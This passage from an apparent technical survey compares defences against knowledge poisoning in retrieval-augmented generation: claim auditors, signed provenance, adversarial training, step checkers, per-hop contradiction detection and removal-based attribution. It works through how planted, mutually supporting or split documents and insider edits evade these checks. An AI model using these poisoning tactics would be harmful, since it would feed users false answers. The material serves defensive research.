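Isolation still lets the answering model read whatever an attacker wrote. Information-flow control restricts which parts of a system may read untrusted text. In CaMeL, as Zhang and colleagues outline it, a protected model plans the steps, and a restricted model extracts the values the plan needs from outside documents. A malicious document can corrupt a value but can't add a step. This limit is useful for an assistant that can send email or move money. It does less for question answering, because an attacker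 who wants the system to say 16 episodes instead of 20 only needs to corrupt a value.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, add a check on the values. Their rule is that no model able to write the final answer may read untrusted documents. They divide the work among four components:

1. The extractor reads the documents and turns them into claim cards, each with an entity, a relation, an object and a source. A sentence saying that research demonstrates coltsfoot supports sleep becomes *coltsfoot, supports, sleep*.
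2. The auditor reads only the cards and gives each claim a risk score.
3. The gate reads the claims that passed and decides whether they are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesiser writes an answer from the approved claims.

The risk score is

*R* = *I*(1 − *S*)

where *I*, the influence, measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves the claim out. *S*, the support, is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim that scores above 0.65 and passes one that scores 0.45 or less. It withholds anything in between.

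Suppose one planted document makes the coltsfoot claim, the claim's influence is 0.9, and no other document agrees. Then *R* = 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9, and the auditor rejects the claim. If the attacker plants enough documents that half of the other claims about coltsfoot agree, *R* falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the claim passes.

A true claim that appears in only one document would also score 0.9. Two true sources might not count as supporting each other, because the objects of their claims must share more than half of their distinct words. For example, "20 episodes" and "twenty episodes" would fail this test because they share only one of three distinct words.

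Yu and colleagues tested the system on about 50 questions from each of five datasets: NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (financial questions). The attacker's claim appeared in 2.1 percent of answers, compared with 27.5 percent with no defence and 14.3 percent with RobustRAG. On unpoisoned questions, the system answered only 60 percent of the time, and on HotpotQA only 40 percent. When it did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system, so Yu and colleagues estimate that it answered about 49 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 53 percent without the defence.

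The figures behind those two averages differ widely. Yu and colleagues measured correctness on three of the five datasets. The fourth column below is the share answered multiplied by the share correct. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct among all questions | Correct with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74 | 86 | 64 | 46 |
| NQ | 50 | 78 | 39 | 66 |
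| MS-MARCO | 79 | 81 | 64 | 67 |

The defence improved results on SciFact but lost more than a third of the correct answers on NQ. The overall estimate is rough, since the undefended figures in the table average 60 percent rather than 53. Yu and colleagues also stress that a refusal is never wrong, while the undefended system gives a wrong answer without warning 47 percent of the time. That 47 percent includes partly correct answers. The judge marked 12 to 30 percent as plainly incorrect, depending on the dataset.

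The samples are small, and the headline rate comes from 5 successful attacks in 241 attempts. In a fresh sample of about 100 SciFact questions, Yu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 46.9 percent of the time against the same design, compared with 2.0 percent in the main test. Without the defence, the rate in the new sample was 65.3 percent. They attribute the increase to questions that retrieved more planted documents, with claims that agreed with one another, and they consider the larger sample more reliable. In the larger NQ sample, attacks succeeded 4.0 percent of the time with the defence and 8.1 percent without it.

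As the worked score suggests, the system's main weakness is planted documents that support each other. When Yu and colleagues wrote several such documents, 70.3 percent of the planted claims got past the auditor. They then had the auditor also check whether each claim was plausible given the model's existing knowledge, which cut attack success on the larger SciFact sample to 26.5 percent. This check helps little with private or recent documents.

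Nobody has tested Cordon-MAS against InceptionRAG. It would probably do fairly well, because the false answer depends on the claim that one team won both tournaments, and no other document supports that claim. The system does poorly on benign multi-hop questions for a related reason. The extractor processes each document separately, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither the auditor nor the gate can detect a chain of inference that runs across documents.

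### How much of this is already an audit

Yu and colleagues present Cordon-MAS as a way of controlling what reaches the final model, in contrast to defences that try to detect poison, but their results suggest that detection matters more. With the auditor removed, the synthesiser still never read a raw document, yet attack success averaged 41 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the undefended system in the main test. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments also gave different rates for the complete system (6 percent in one and 2.1 percent in the other). Still, restricting the text seems to have achieved little without a check on the claims, since a claim card strips out persuasive wording but can still contain a false statement.

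The auditor also does part of the reasoning audit that Zhang and colleagues call for. Its support score is a weak soundness check because it looks for support only among the retrieved documents. Its influence score measures which premises the answer depends on. The auditor does not check validity, meaning whether the claims together imply the answer. Cordon-MAS is therefore better evidence for a partial reasoning audit than for having no audit.

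### Noticing a contradiction and answering anyway

A simpler option is to tell the answering model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious claims. Yu and colleagues tried this on 50 questions each from SciFact and NQ. Attack success fell from 34 to 24 percent, while Cordon-MAS reduced it to zero on the same questions. They conclude that a model can detect a contradiction in its written reasoning and still endorse the planted claim, which they call the monitoring-control gap.

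Their data only partly support this conclusion. They don't report how many of the traces behind the bad answers had flagged a contradiction, and a bad answer from a model that missed the contradiction would be an ordinary detection failure. The rates are also hard to reconcile. The model answered that it didn't know on 82 percent of poisoned questions and endorsed the false claim on 24 percent, so at least 6 percent of its answers must have done both. Repeating the claim and then declining to commit to an answer is a different failure from confidently agreeing with it.

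Another of their tests fits the idea of a gap better. One model call labelled the whole set of documents dangerous or safe, and a second call wrote the answer. If the label was "dangerous", the second call received no documents and the model answered from memory, so it didn't have to act on its own suspicion. Attack success was 10 percent. But a model that only looks for danger may also look more carefully, and this test can't separate the two effects.

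Yu and colleagues also propose a mechanism, in an argument they call informal. A language model can't inspect a word without giving it some attention, and whatever it attends to contributes to its later computation. This shows that planted text always has some influence on a model that reads it, but not that the influence changes the answer. The argument also applies to part of Cordon-MAS, because its extractor reads the same text.

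Even weak evidence of a gap should affect how a deployer uses an audit. A warning that the auditor adds to the model's context may have no effect. Ordinary code that withholds the answer when the audit fails works regardless of how the model responds to a warning, and it is easy to add.

### Checking where a document came from

A defender can also act before retrieval. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compares a poisoned collection to a compromised software supply chain and borrows the remedy of requiring proof of origin. Each document carries a digital signature that covers its content, its source and the time of signing. The system rejects a new document if the signature is missing or forged.

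Signed documents also receive a trust value, from 1.0 for federal law to 0.3 for public comments, and the retriever multiplies similarity by trust. A public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27, so it ranks below a tax agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust value of 0.8, which scores 0.56. An outsider would need a valid signature for each of the two InceptionRAG passages to plant them, even if both looked harmless.

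Signatures don't stop an insider who holds a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing collection. It flags documents that cover the same subject as an authoritative document but don't closely match it, and documents that resemble too few others.

Patil tested the system on 500 NQ passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. No attack that added documents succeeded, including those by insiders who knew the defence and planted supporting documents. With signatures alone, insiders succeeded 8 to 11 percent of the time, the same as with no defence. The comparison checks alone also stopped every attack, so in this experiment the signatures added nothing measurable. The attacks were fairly weak, succeeding at most 13 percent of the time against an undefended system.

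RAGShield failed when insiders edited existing documents instead of adding new ones. Patil changed one number in each of 20 passages, such as 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5 percent of questions. The comparison checks examine only new documents. Running them on edits might not have helped, because they rely on embeddings, and the edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. A simpler remedy is to require fresh approval for any edit and to detect edits by storing a cryptographic hash of each approved document, a short code that changes whenever the text does.

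The checks also rely on the collection being clean at the start. Attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time when 5 percent of the collection was already poisoned, and 12.9 percent of the time when 10 percent or more was.

The larger assumption is that someone signs the documents. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register but that most government documents have no such infrastructure, and the experiment used simulated signatures. A partly signed collection still helps, according to a bound that Patil derives:

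attack success ≤ (1 − *p*) × (attack success with no defence)

where *p* is the share of documents with valid signatures. If 90 percent are signed and attacks would otherwise succeed 13 percent of the time, the bound is 1.3 percent. This treats the risk as if it were spread evenly. An attacker who can write to the unsigned tenth may choose questions that only those documents answer, and for such questions the bound offers little comfort.

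Checking provenance works for a law firm or a tax office, which can identify who wrote each of its documents. An agent that searches the open web can label each page with its origin but can't reject every unsigned page. A signature also doesn't guarantee that a document is true or relevant to the question.

### Training the model on attacks

All of these defences restrict what the model may read or combine. *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that changes the model instead of restricting the passages. CARE is meant for systems that search several times before answering, where retrieval may return irrelevant or fabricated documents.

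CARE alternates between two steps. One revises misleading documents so that the model's answers get lower scores from a reward model that judges accuracy. The other uses reinforcement learning to train the answering model to score well despite those documents. The samples get harder as training goes on. Ren and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in several noisy settings. They contrast CARE with training on a fixed set of noisy examples, which adapts poorly to long and complicated contexts.

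Unlike isolation, this approach may still let the model combine information from different passages. It depends on real attacks resembling those in training and on the reward model distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It also provides no guarantee like RobustRAG's certificates, so a new kind of attack might succeed without warning. Ren and colleagues published CARE before InceptionRAG appeared, and it is unknown whether the training also protects against a false conclusion split between two passages. Deployers that rent a closed model usually can't train it this way.

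## Checking each reasoning step against its evidence

A step checker tests whether a system's claims imply its answer. It splits the derivation into steps, links each step to its premises, scores whether those premises entail the step (meaning the step must be true whenever they are), and combines the scores into a verdict. The auditor in Cordon-MAS scores claims one at a time and does not check whether the approved claims imply the answer.

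The steps usually come from the model's reasoning trace, so the checker evaluates the argument the model wrote down, which may not be how the model reached the answer.

### Splitting, linking and combining

The question about Ryu Hye-young splits into three steps: she played Bo-ra in *Reply 1988*, the series has 20 episodes, and so the answer is 20. Each step should be small enough for a single judgement. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a model to judge, true or false, whether each step's premises entail its conclusion and whether the step is a single, indivisible inference. In *HiPRAG* (2025), the search agent marks where each piece of reasoning, search and interim conclusion begins and ends, so ordinary code can separate them.

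*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks only the claims in the finished response, which takes less work than checking each step but won't show where an earlier error arose.

Errors in linking a step to its evidence cause false failures. If the third step above cites only the passage with the episode count, the checker will reject it, although the reasoning is fine. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), a study of derivations written by people, likewise notes that a step can fail because the inference is bad, because its citation leaves out a relevant premise, or because someone mistranslated it into logic.

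Suppose the checker gives step *i* a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. There are two common ways to combine the scores of *n* steps:

weakest-step score = min(*s₁*, *s₂*, …, *sₙ*)

product score = *s₁* × *s₂* × … × *sₙ*

Scoring derivations by their weakest step can rank them differently than scoring them by the product of their step scores. A derivation with three steps that score 0.90 each has a weakest-step score of 0.90 and a product of 0.729. One with steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75 has a lower weakest-step score, 0.75, but a higher product, 0.735.

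If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole derivation is right. Real scores are rarely that well calibrated, and the product also falls when a model writes more steps. Six steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.74, while two give 0.90. The weakest-step score ignores length, so six slightly doubtful steps score no worse than one.

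Neither formula tests whether the last step answers the question. If the user asks for the official winner and the agent reports the film announced first, the agent could still score well on every step. The checker has to separately compare the final conclusion with the question.

### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model is a small classifier that reads a premise and a conclusion and estimates whether the first supports the second. A large language model can also judge this, but it takes more compute per step, and the small model may be good enough for simple claims. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) tried both on explanations of speakers' emotions. Ordinary code first confirmed that the cited evidence existed, and then each model judged whether it supported the claim. The two reached the same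 level of agreement, so the researchers kept the small one. They ran the check only on predictions already known to be wrong, so the experiment didn't measure how often it raises false alarms on correct ones.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks each step while the answering model is still reasoning. Each step must amount to one triple, meaning two entities and the relation between them, such as *Reply 1988, number of episodes, 20*. A separate 8-billion-parameter model checks that the step connects to the earlier ones, that its entities appear in the passages, and that the passages support the relation. If the step fails, this model explains the fault and suggests a correction, and the answering model tries again, up to three times.

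The tests covered five answering models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with ten passages per question. With a separate model checking the steps, average accuracy rose from 76.7 to 85.6 percent. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, from 63.9 to 75.6 percent, where questions tend to need longer chains. When the answering models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell to 75.2 percent, which is a good reason to use a separate checker.

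Some of the gain probably comes from the checker helping to answer the question. The five models started between 66.6 and 80.7 percent accuracy and all finished between 84.3 and 86.3 percent, as expected if the suggested corrections supplied much of the content. Kwon and colleagues also tested three of the models with a version that explained the fault without suggesting a correction. Accuracy was then about four points above the better of the two baselines, compared with six to eleven points for the full system. The smaller gain is a better measure of the value of detecting bad steps. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, each gained about three points from the full system on 300 questions.

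Before the test, Kwon and colleagues removed questions for which they could find no complete chain of triples in the benchmark's own supporting passages. These made up 3 percent of HotpotQA's validation questions and 14 percent of MuSiQue's. The removed questions have accepted answers, so a deployed checker with the same strict rule would reject some right answers because a passage leaves something unstated. After a failed check, a system can search again instead of refusing to answer. When Kwon and colleagues withheld one needed passage and let the checker write a search query for it, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 85.8 percent on a small sample.

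The tests did not include planted documents. The system counts a step as valid if the supplied passages support it, so a step supported by a planted document would pass.

### Reward models trained on searches

A process reward model scores each step of a derivation. Developers mostly use these models to train other models or to choose among candidate answers, but an auditor could use the same scores. Many were built for mathematics, where a step doesn't have to agree with a retrieved document.

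In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check each step of retrieval-augmented reasoning. They sampled 16 derivations for each of 2,000 multi-hop questions and used a larger model to label every step for its logic and its evidence. The smaller model then learned from about 31,700 of these derivations to write a short rationale and a verdict for each step.

To compare reward models, the researchers sampled up to 128 derivations per question and chose an answer by voting, weighting each derivation's vote by the score of its weakest step. On HotpotQA, voting weighted by the new model reached an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for unweighted voting and 53.9 for voting weighted by VersaPRM, a general-purpose reward model. On the other two datasets, the new model beat unweighted voting by 1.6 and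 2.6 points.

Kim and colleagues also tried taking the derivation with the highest score. With VersaPRM and a reward model for mathematics, the answers got worse as the number of candidates grew. They attribute this to high scores for plausible derivations that had no basis in the documents. With more candidates, such a derivation was more likely to score highest. An attacker who can test many passages against a checker could exploit the same weakness.

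Searching also complicates the weakest-step rule. An agent can recover from a bad query by writing a better one, so Kim and colleagues kept the steps after an error in their training data. The weakest-step score still penalises the whole derivation for the abandoned query. An auditor might do better to score only the steps that lead to the final answer, if it can identify them.

The labels are another source of error. On a sample of 500, the labelling model and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models could also agree on a label that is wrong.

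Other reward models score progress towards a known answer. *PRInTS* (2025) runs the agent many times from just before a step and from just after it:

information gain = (share of runs after the step that end in the right answer) − (share before it)

If three runs in ten succeed before a search and eight in ten after it, the search scores 0.5. A model then learns to predict these scores. *ProRAG* (2026) also labels steps by exploring many continuations. In *ABSeeker* (2026), the scorer receives the full set of clues that lead to the answer. Each step starts at 1.0. In one example, a search that finds a correct clue gets 1.8, and a step that abandons the correct candidate gets 0.2.

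A live auditor has neither the right answer nor the clues, so it could use the PRInTS predictor but not the ABSeeker scorer. A step can also make progress without being well supported, since a lucky guess raises the chance of success. There is also little evidence on how well these methods work in long searches. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for scoring search steps were not tested on questions that take dozens of searches.

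### Translating the steps into logic

A logic solver can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises, while a model judge can only estimate whether it does. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. The Z3 solver then tests whether the step follows from what the derivation has already established.

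In their example, a child qualifies for a benefit if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the trace states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the birth year alone, so the language model proposes a missing premise from common sense:

age in a given year ≤ that year − birth year

With this premise, the step follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. Charlie then qualifies under the rule in the source document. A step fails if it contradicts the established statements, or if the system can't translate it or find premises that support it.

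The example also shows that a solver uses only the premises it is given. Feng and colleagues write that the false step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about age, but a ten-year-old satisfies both limits, so the solver would find the step unsupported rather than contradictory. A contradiction would also require a premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age.

They tested the method on rule puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the translation. The last column below is calculated by subtraction from their other figures. All figures are percentages.

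| Dataset | Derivations that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right on the puzzles, but very weak evidence on BioASQ, the dataset most like a RAG system. Withholding every failed answer on BioASQ would remove three-quarters of the answers, and four-fifths of those removed would have been right. Some of these right answers may have rested on bad reasoning, so their failures may not all be false alarms. When the model revised its failed derivations using the solver's feedback, the pass rates rose to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 percent. Newer models would probably translate better.

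A solver's proof applies only to the translated formulas. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which "greater than" becomes "less than" in translation. The solver correctly returns the same verdict for both versions, but the altered one no longer matches the text. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for translations that turn an invalid step into a true formula or a valid step into a false one. One safeguard is to translate the formula back and compare it with the original text. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that translations that pass such a check still need expert review before they are used in safety-critical work.

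Translation is more practical when the rules are few and fixed. *interwhen* (2026) turns a company's written policy, such as a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, into checking programs before the system goes into use. The system accepts a checking program only after proving that it matches the formal rule, runs the programs at each step, and withholds the result if the model can't comply. A person could review a few dozen such rules once, but a RAG system retrieves different passages for every question, so nobody can review the translations in advance.

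A checker that supplies missing common-sense premises might also pass invalid steps. In the invalid derivation about Ryu Hye-young, nothing connected Bo-ra with *Reply 1988*, but such a checker might add that link from the language model's memory. Feng and colleagues have a second model judge the added premises, and it found 93.0 percent of the common-sense ones acceptable on BioASQ. An auditor should at least report which premises the checker added.

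### A valid argument from false premises

Suppose the system has answered "Argentina" to the World Cup question, and its trace shows the deduction from the two passages that Zhang and colleagues planted. The entailment scores below are invented, but a good checker should give similar ones.

| Step | Premises | Entailment score | Check against outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina won the 2016 Olympics. | Attribute passage | 0.99 | Fails, because Brazil won |
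| The same team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. | Bridge passage | 0.98 | Requires knowing who won the World Cup |
| Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. | The two steps above | 0.97 | Not needed, because this is the conclusion |

The weakest-step score is 0.97 and the product of the step scores is 0.94, so the audit passes at any threshold an operator is likely to set. The first two steps repeat their passages, and the third follows from those two steps. A more accurate checker would only raise the scores.

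The other methods would probably do no better. SAFE's checks would pass because the passages support both triples and the triples connect. VeriCoT would give the operator a formal proof of a false answer, because its solver would prove the conclusion and its premise judge would approve both premises. For premises taken from a document, the judge checks only whether the document contains them.

With little extra work, an auditor could check the derivation against all ten passages instead of only the two it cites. VeriCoT compares each new step with statements already in the derivation, so it would miss a passage that names France unless the trace used it. The auditor could translate the claims in every retrieved passage into logic and add the rule that a tournament has one winner. The solver would then find that the statements can't all be true, a contradiction that comparing them in pairs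 would miss. But it couldn't identify which statement is false, and the method works only if an accurate passage was retrieved. Collections that nobody has tampered with also contain contradictions, such as old and new population figures, so this check could raise many false alarms. None of these studies tested it against InceptionRAG.

### Looking for a rival answer at each hop

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, a defence that checks for contradictions one hop at a time. GraphRAG systems turn their documents into a graph of entities and relationships and retrieve part of that graph for each question. HoG-GRAG examines the retrieved part before the model writes an answer.

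The defence splits the question into ordered subquestions, such as which team Ron Baxter played for and which conference that team competes in. For each subquestion, a model lists every answer that the retrieved evidence states, without choosing between them. If the model lists exactly one answer, the defence inserts it into the next subquestion. If the model lists none or several, the defence flags the hop as possibly poisoned.

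The system then tries to repair the evidence by removing suspect entities and relationships and adding the minimum needed to complete the chain. If several answers remain at the last hop, it selects the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops. This method can fail when answers tie. In one case, 1857 and 1860 scored equally as the year the Old Trafford cricket ground opened, and the system wrongly selected 1860.

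Noughabi and colleagues tested the method on two GraphRAG systems, using 300 poisoned and 300 clean two-hop questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The method flagged 71 to 83 percent of the poisoned questions and 6 to 9 percent of the clean ones. The clean questions were all ones that the system already answered correctly, so false alarms could be more common on harder questions.

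The method misses a false chain when its steps are consistent and the true evidence isn't there to contradict them. In the Ron Baxter case, the first hop correctly gave the University of Texas, but the only conference in the evidence retrieved for the second hop was a planted one. With no rival answer, the method raised no alarm. In another case, poisoned evidence at the first hop changed the name of a bowl game to the Rose Bowl. The second hop then found a stadium for the Rose Bowl, and the chain finished without an alarm.

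InceptionRAG might evade the detector for a different reason. The World Cup question has only one hop, and France is the only answer stated outright in the evidence. The detector would find one candidate and raise no alarm, while the answering model could still combine the two planted claims and answer Argentina. An operator could catch this by comparing the detector's answer with the system's, although HoG-GRAG as published does not include that comparison.

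### Testing the premises

A soundness check needs a reference that the attacker can't write to. Searching the same collection again doesn't qualify, because an attacker who planted passages there can plant more to corroborate them. The check also needs a way to tell whether two sources are independent, and a rule for premises that no source confirms or contradicts.

Suppose the auditor accepts a premise once *c* separate sources support it, and the attacker controls *m* sources that look separate. The attacker can supply all the support needed whenever

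*m* ≥ *c*

If the auditor requires two sources for each premise, an attacker can get a false premise accepted by publishing it on two websites they own, unless the auditor knows the sites share an owner. Identical wording would reveal the connection, but a language model can easily write the same claim in two different ways. Requiring more sources makes the attack harder, but it also makes the auditor reject more true premises.

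Planted support also defeats the check more easily when few other sources cover the subject. Thousands of accurate reports describe the 2016 Olympic final, so a few planted pages would contradict nearly everything else the auditor found. For a minor television series, the attacker's pages might be most of what exists. An encyclopedia copy saved before the attack would exclude anything planted later, but it would also lack recent facts.

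A language model's own memory is another possible reference, and an attacker can't change it by adding documents to the collection. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, use it to score evidence before the system builds a chain of reasoning. They break each document into triples, and a model rates each triple from 0 to 10 using what it already knows. It considers whether the subject and object are real and then whether the stated relation holds between them. The system combines this credibility score with relevance:

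reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The chosen value, α = 0.4, gives credibility more weight than relevance. Suppose credibility is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the claim that Argentina won the 2016 Olympics has a relevance of 0.8. If the model classifies the claim as false and rates its credibility 0.1, reliability is 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38. If a claim about an invented series has the same relevance, but the model cannot determine whether it is true and rates its credibility 0.5, reliability is higher, at 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62.

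A selector model then builds chains from the most reliable triples, adding one at a time, and the system multiplies the probabilities of the selector's choices to get each chain's confidence. For example, two choices with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of 0.56. This score measures how strongly the selector preferred those triples, not the probability that they are true.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted document per question. In their ideal setting, they gave every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every planted document a score of 1. In the realistic setting, a model assigned the scores. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. Llama 3 8B answered the questions, and the ReliableRAG results are for the version that gives the model triples instead of whole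 documents.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, nothing planted | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG, one planted document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Dropping low-rated documents, scores from a model | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

The ideal setting removes the hard part of the task by identifying the planted documents for the system. With realistic scores, ReliableRAG is still far better than no defence, but on HotpotQA it beats the much simpler method of dropping low-rated documents by only 1.7 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it outperforms ordinary RAG run without planted documents, so some of the benefit must come from organising the evidence well.

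The rating model separated planted from Wikipedia documents with an AUC of 0.86, but its AUC for single triples was only 0.67. AUC is the probability that a random Wikipedia item gets a higher score than a random planted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The figure for triples may be unfairly low, because a planted document can contain true statements and the test counts high scores for those as mistakes. In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with a better rating model, Qwen3.5-35B, raised exact matches on HotpotQA from 34.4 to 41.3 percent.

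The planted documents in this test directly supported a false answer. On the World Cup question, the ratings might well expose the claim about the Olympics, since the true result is widely known. Like the plausibility check in Cordon-MAS, the ratings would help less with private or recent documents.

### How false alarms add up

An audit that rejects an answer when any step fails becomes stricter with every step. If the checker wrongly fails a sound step with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the probability of rejecting a sound derivation of *n* steps is

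1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A checker with a false alarm rate of 5 percent per step rejects about 10 percent of sound two-step derivations, 26 percent of six-step ones and 40 percent of ten-step ones. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent for six steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.85 percent.

A false-alarm rate of five percent per hop is realistic. HoG-GRAG wrongly flags 6 to 9 percent of clean two-hop questions, or about 3 to 5 percent per hop. If that rate held for longer questions, HoG-GRAG would wrongly flag 17 to 25 percent of clean six-hop questions.

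A checker's errors on different steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A checker that misreads a name may wrongly reject every step that contains it, so false alarms would cluster in fewer derivations. If each of six steps has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the derivation could range from 5 percent, if the errors always occur together, to 30 percent, if they never do.

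Letting the model revise a failed step makes false alarms less harmful, because a sound step usually gets another chance, but it also gives bad steps another chance. Suppose a checker catches a bad step 80 percent of the time, and a misled model keeps generating equally bad ones. SAFE allows three retries, so the model has four attempts, and the checker has a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance of catching all four. A bad step would therefore get through 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the system stopped at the first failure.

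## Removing evidence to find what an answer depends on

In counterfactual attribution, the auditor removes one or more passages, runs the system again and measures how the answer changes. This method doesn't use the written argument, so the auditor can test a planted passage that the argument leaves out, which a step checker never examines.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something that nothing in the prompt supports, a corroborative method may find no source, while a contributive method should find the misread passage. Removing evidence is a contributive method, and a deployer can use it even with a rented model.

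### One passage at a time

Let *N* be the set of retrieved passages, and let *v*(*S*) measure how strongly the system gives the answer in question when it sees only the passages in *S*. In the simplest version, *v* is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can use the probability of the original answer instead, which picks up smaller changes. The leave-one-out score of passage *i* is

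LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built this test into *ProvenAI*, a system that retrieves ten passages per question. They switched the test off when they ran the system on all 7,405 HotpotQA validation questions, because it takes about 11 runs per question instead of one. In a worked example, removing one of the cited sources had little effect on the output, while removing any of seven uncited sources changed it.

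The measurement behind this apparent problem with citations was crude. Faizan and Alharthi couldn't get the model's probabilities from the software, so they compared the wording and citations of the two outputs, and rewording alone counted as a change. They also classed a passage as influential if its score reached the median for that question, so about half the passages would normally qualify.

### Two passages that work only together

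In the World Cup example, call the attribute passage (Argentina won the 2016 Olympics) A and the bridge passage (the same team won both tournaments) B. Let *v* be 1 if the system answers Argentina. Neither passage produces that answer alone, and both together do, so *v*(A) = *v*(B) = *v*(none) = 0 and *v*(AB) = 1. The pairwise interaction is

*I*(A, B) = *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

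The interaction is positive when the passages' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. For example, two passages that each state the false answer outright would give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Leave-one-out also detects this pair. The deduction fails if either A or B is removed, so each passage scores 1. A falsehood split across two passages is easier to break by removing a passage than one that several passages repeat, because it needs both parts.

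If a third passage repeats A, the model can still answer Argentina after the auditor removes A by combining the copy with B, so A's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. The copy also scores 0, and only B scores 1. The test therefore misses the answer's dependence on the claim about the Olympics, which is the easier of the two claims to check.

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles copies better. It is the average rise in *v* when passage *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the passages one at a time to an empty prompt. With only A and B, whichever is added second completes the deduction, so each has a value of 1/2. With the copy, there are six orders. B completes the deduction in the four where it doesn't come first, and A does so only in the order B, A, copy.

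| Score | A and B | A, B and a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A 1, B 1 | A 0, copy 0, B 1 |
| Shapley value | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/6, copy 1/6, B 2/3 |
| Interaction of A and B, adding them to an empty prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of A and B, removing them from the full prompt | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same formula from different starting points. Removing passages from the full prompt misses the pair once there is a copy, for the same reason that leave-one-out misses A. Starting from an empty prompt finds the pair but also leaves out the genuine passages that name France, so a planted pair could look decisive even if those passages would outweigh it in the real prompt.

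Removing each of ten passages in turn takes 10 runs. Calculating every pairwise interaction takes 56, one for each of the 45 pairs, one for each passage alone and one for the empty prompt. Exact Shapley values require a run for each of the 1,024 subsets, including the empty and full prompts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that this calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

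### How often evidence repeats

Honest documents often repeat facts too. A company's annual report may give the same profit figure in a chart, a table and a summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the questions they examined about long reports and papers depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark had marked as evidence. The share was 28 percent in a second benchmark, whose candidate passages came from a retriever. This figure is more relevant to RAG because a retriever that selects passages by similarity will tend to fetch copies together.

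Yuan and colleagues then covered evidence and asked four models again. When the pages contained another copy of the fact, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers stayed correct after the researchers covered only the marked location. After they covered every copy they knew of, 20 to 53 percent stayed correct. Covering only the marked location would therefore have failed to identify many answers that depended on the fact. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose the questions because the pages contained copies of the fact.

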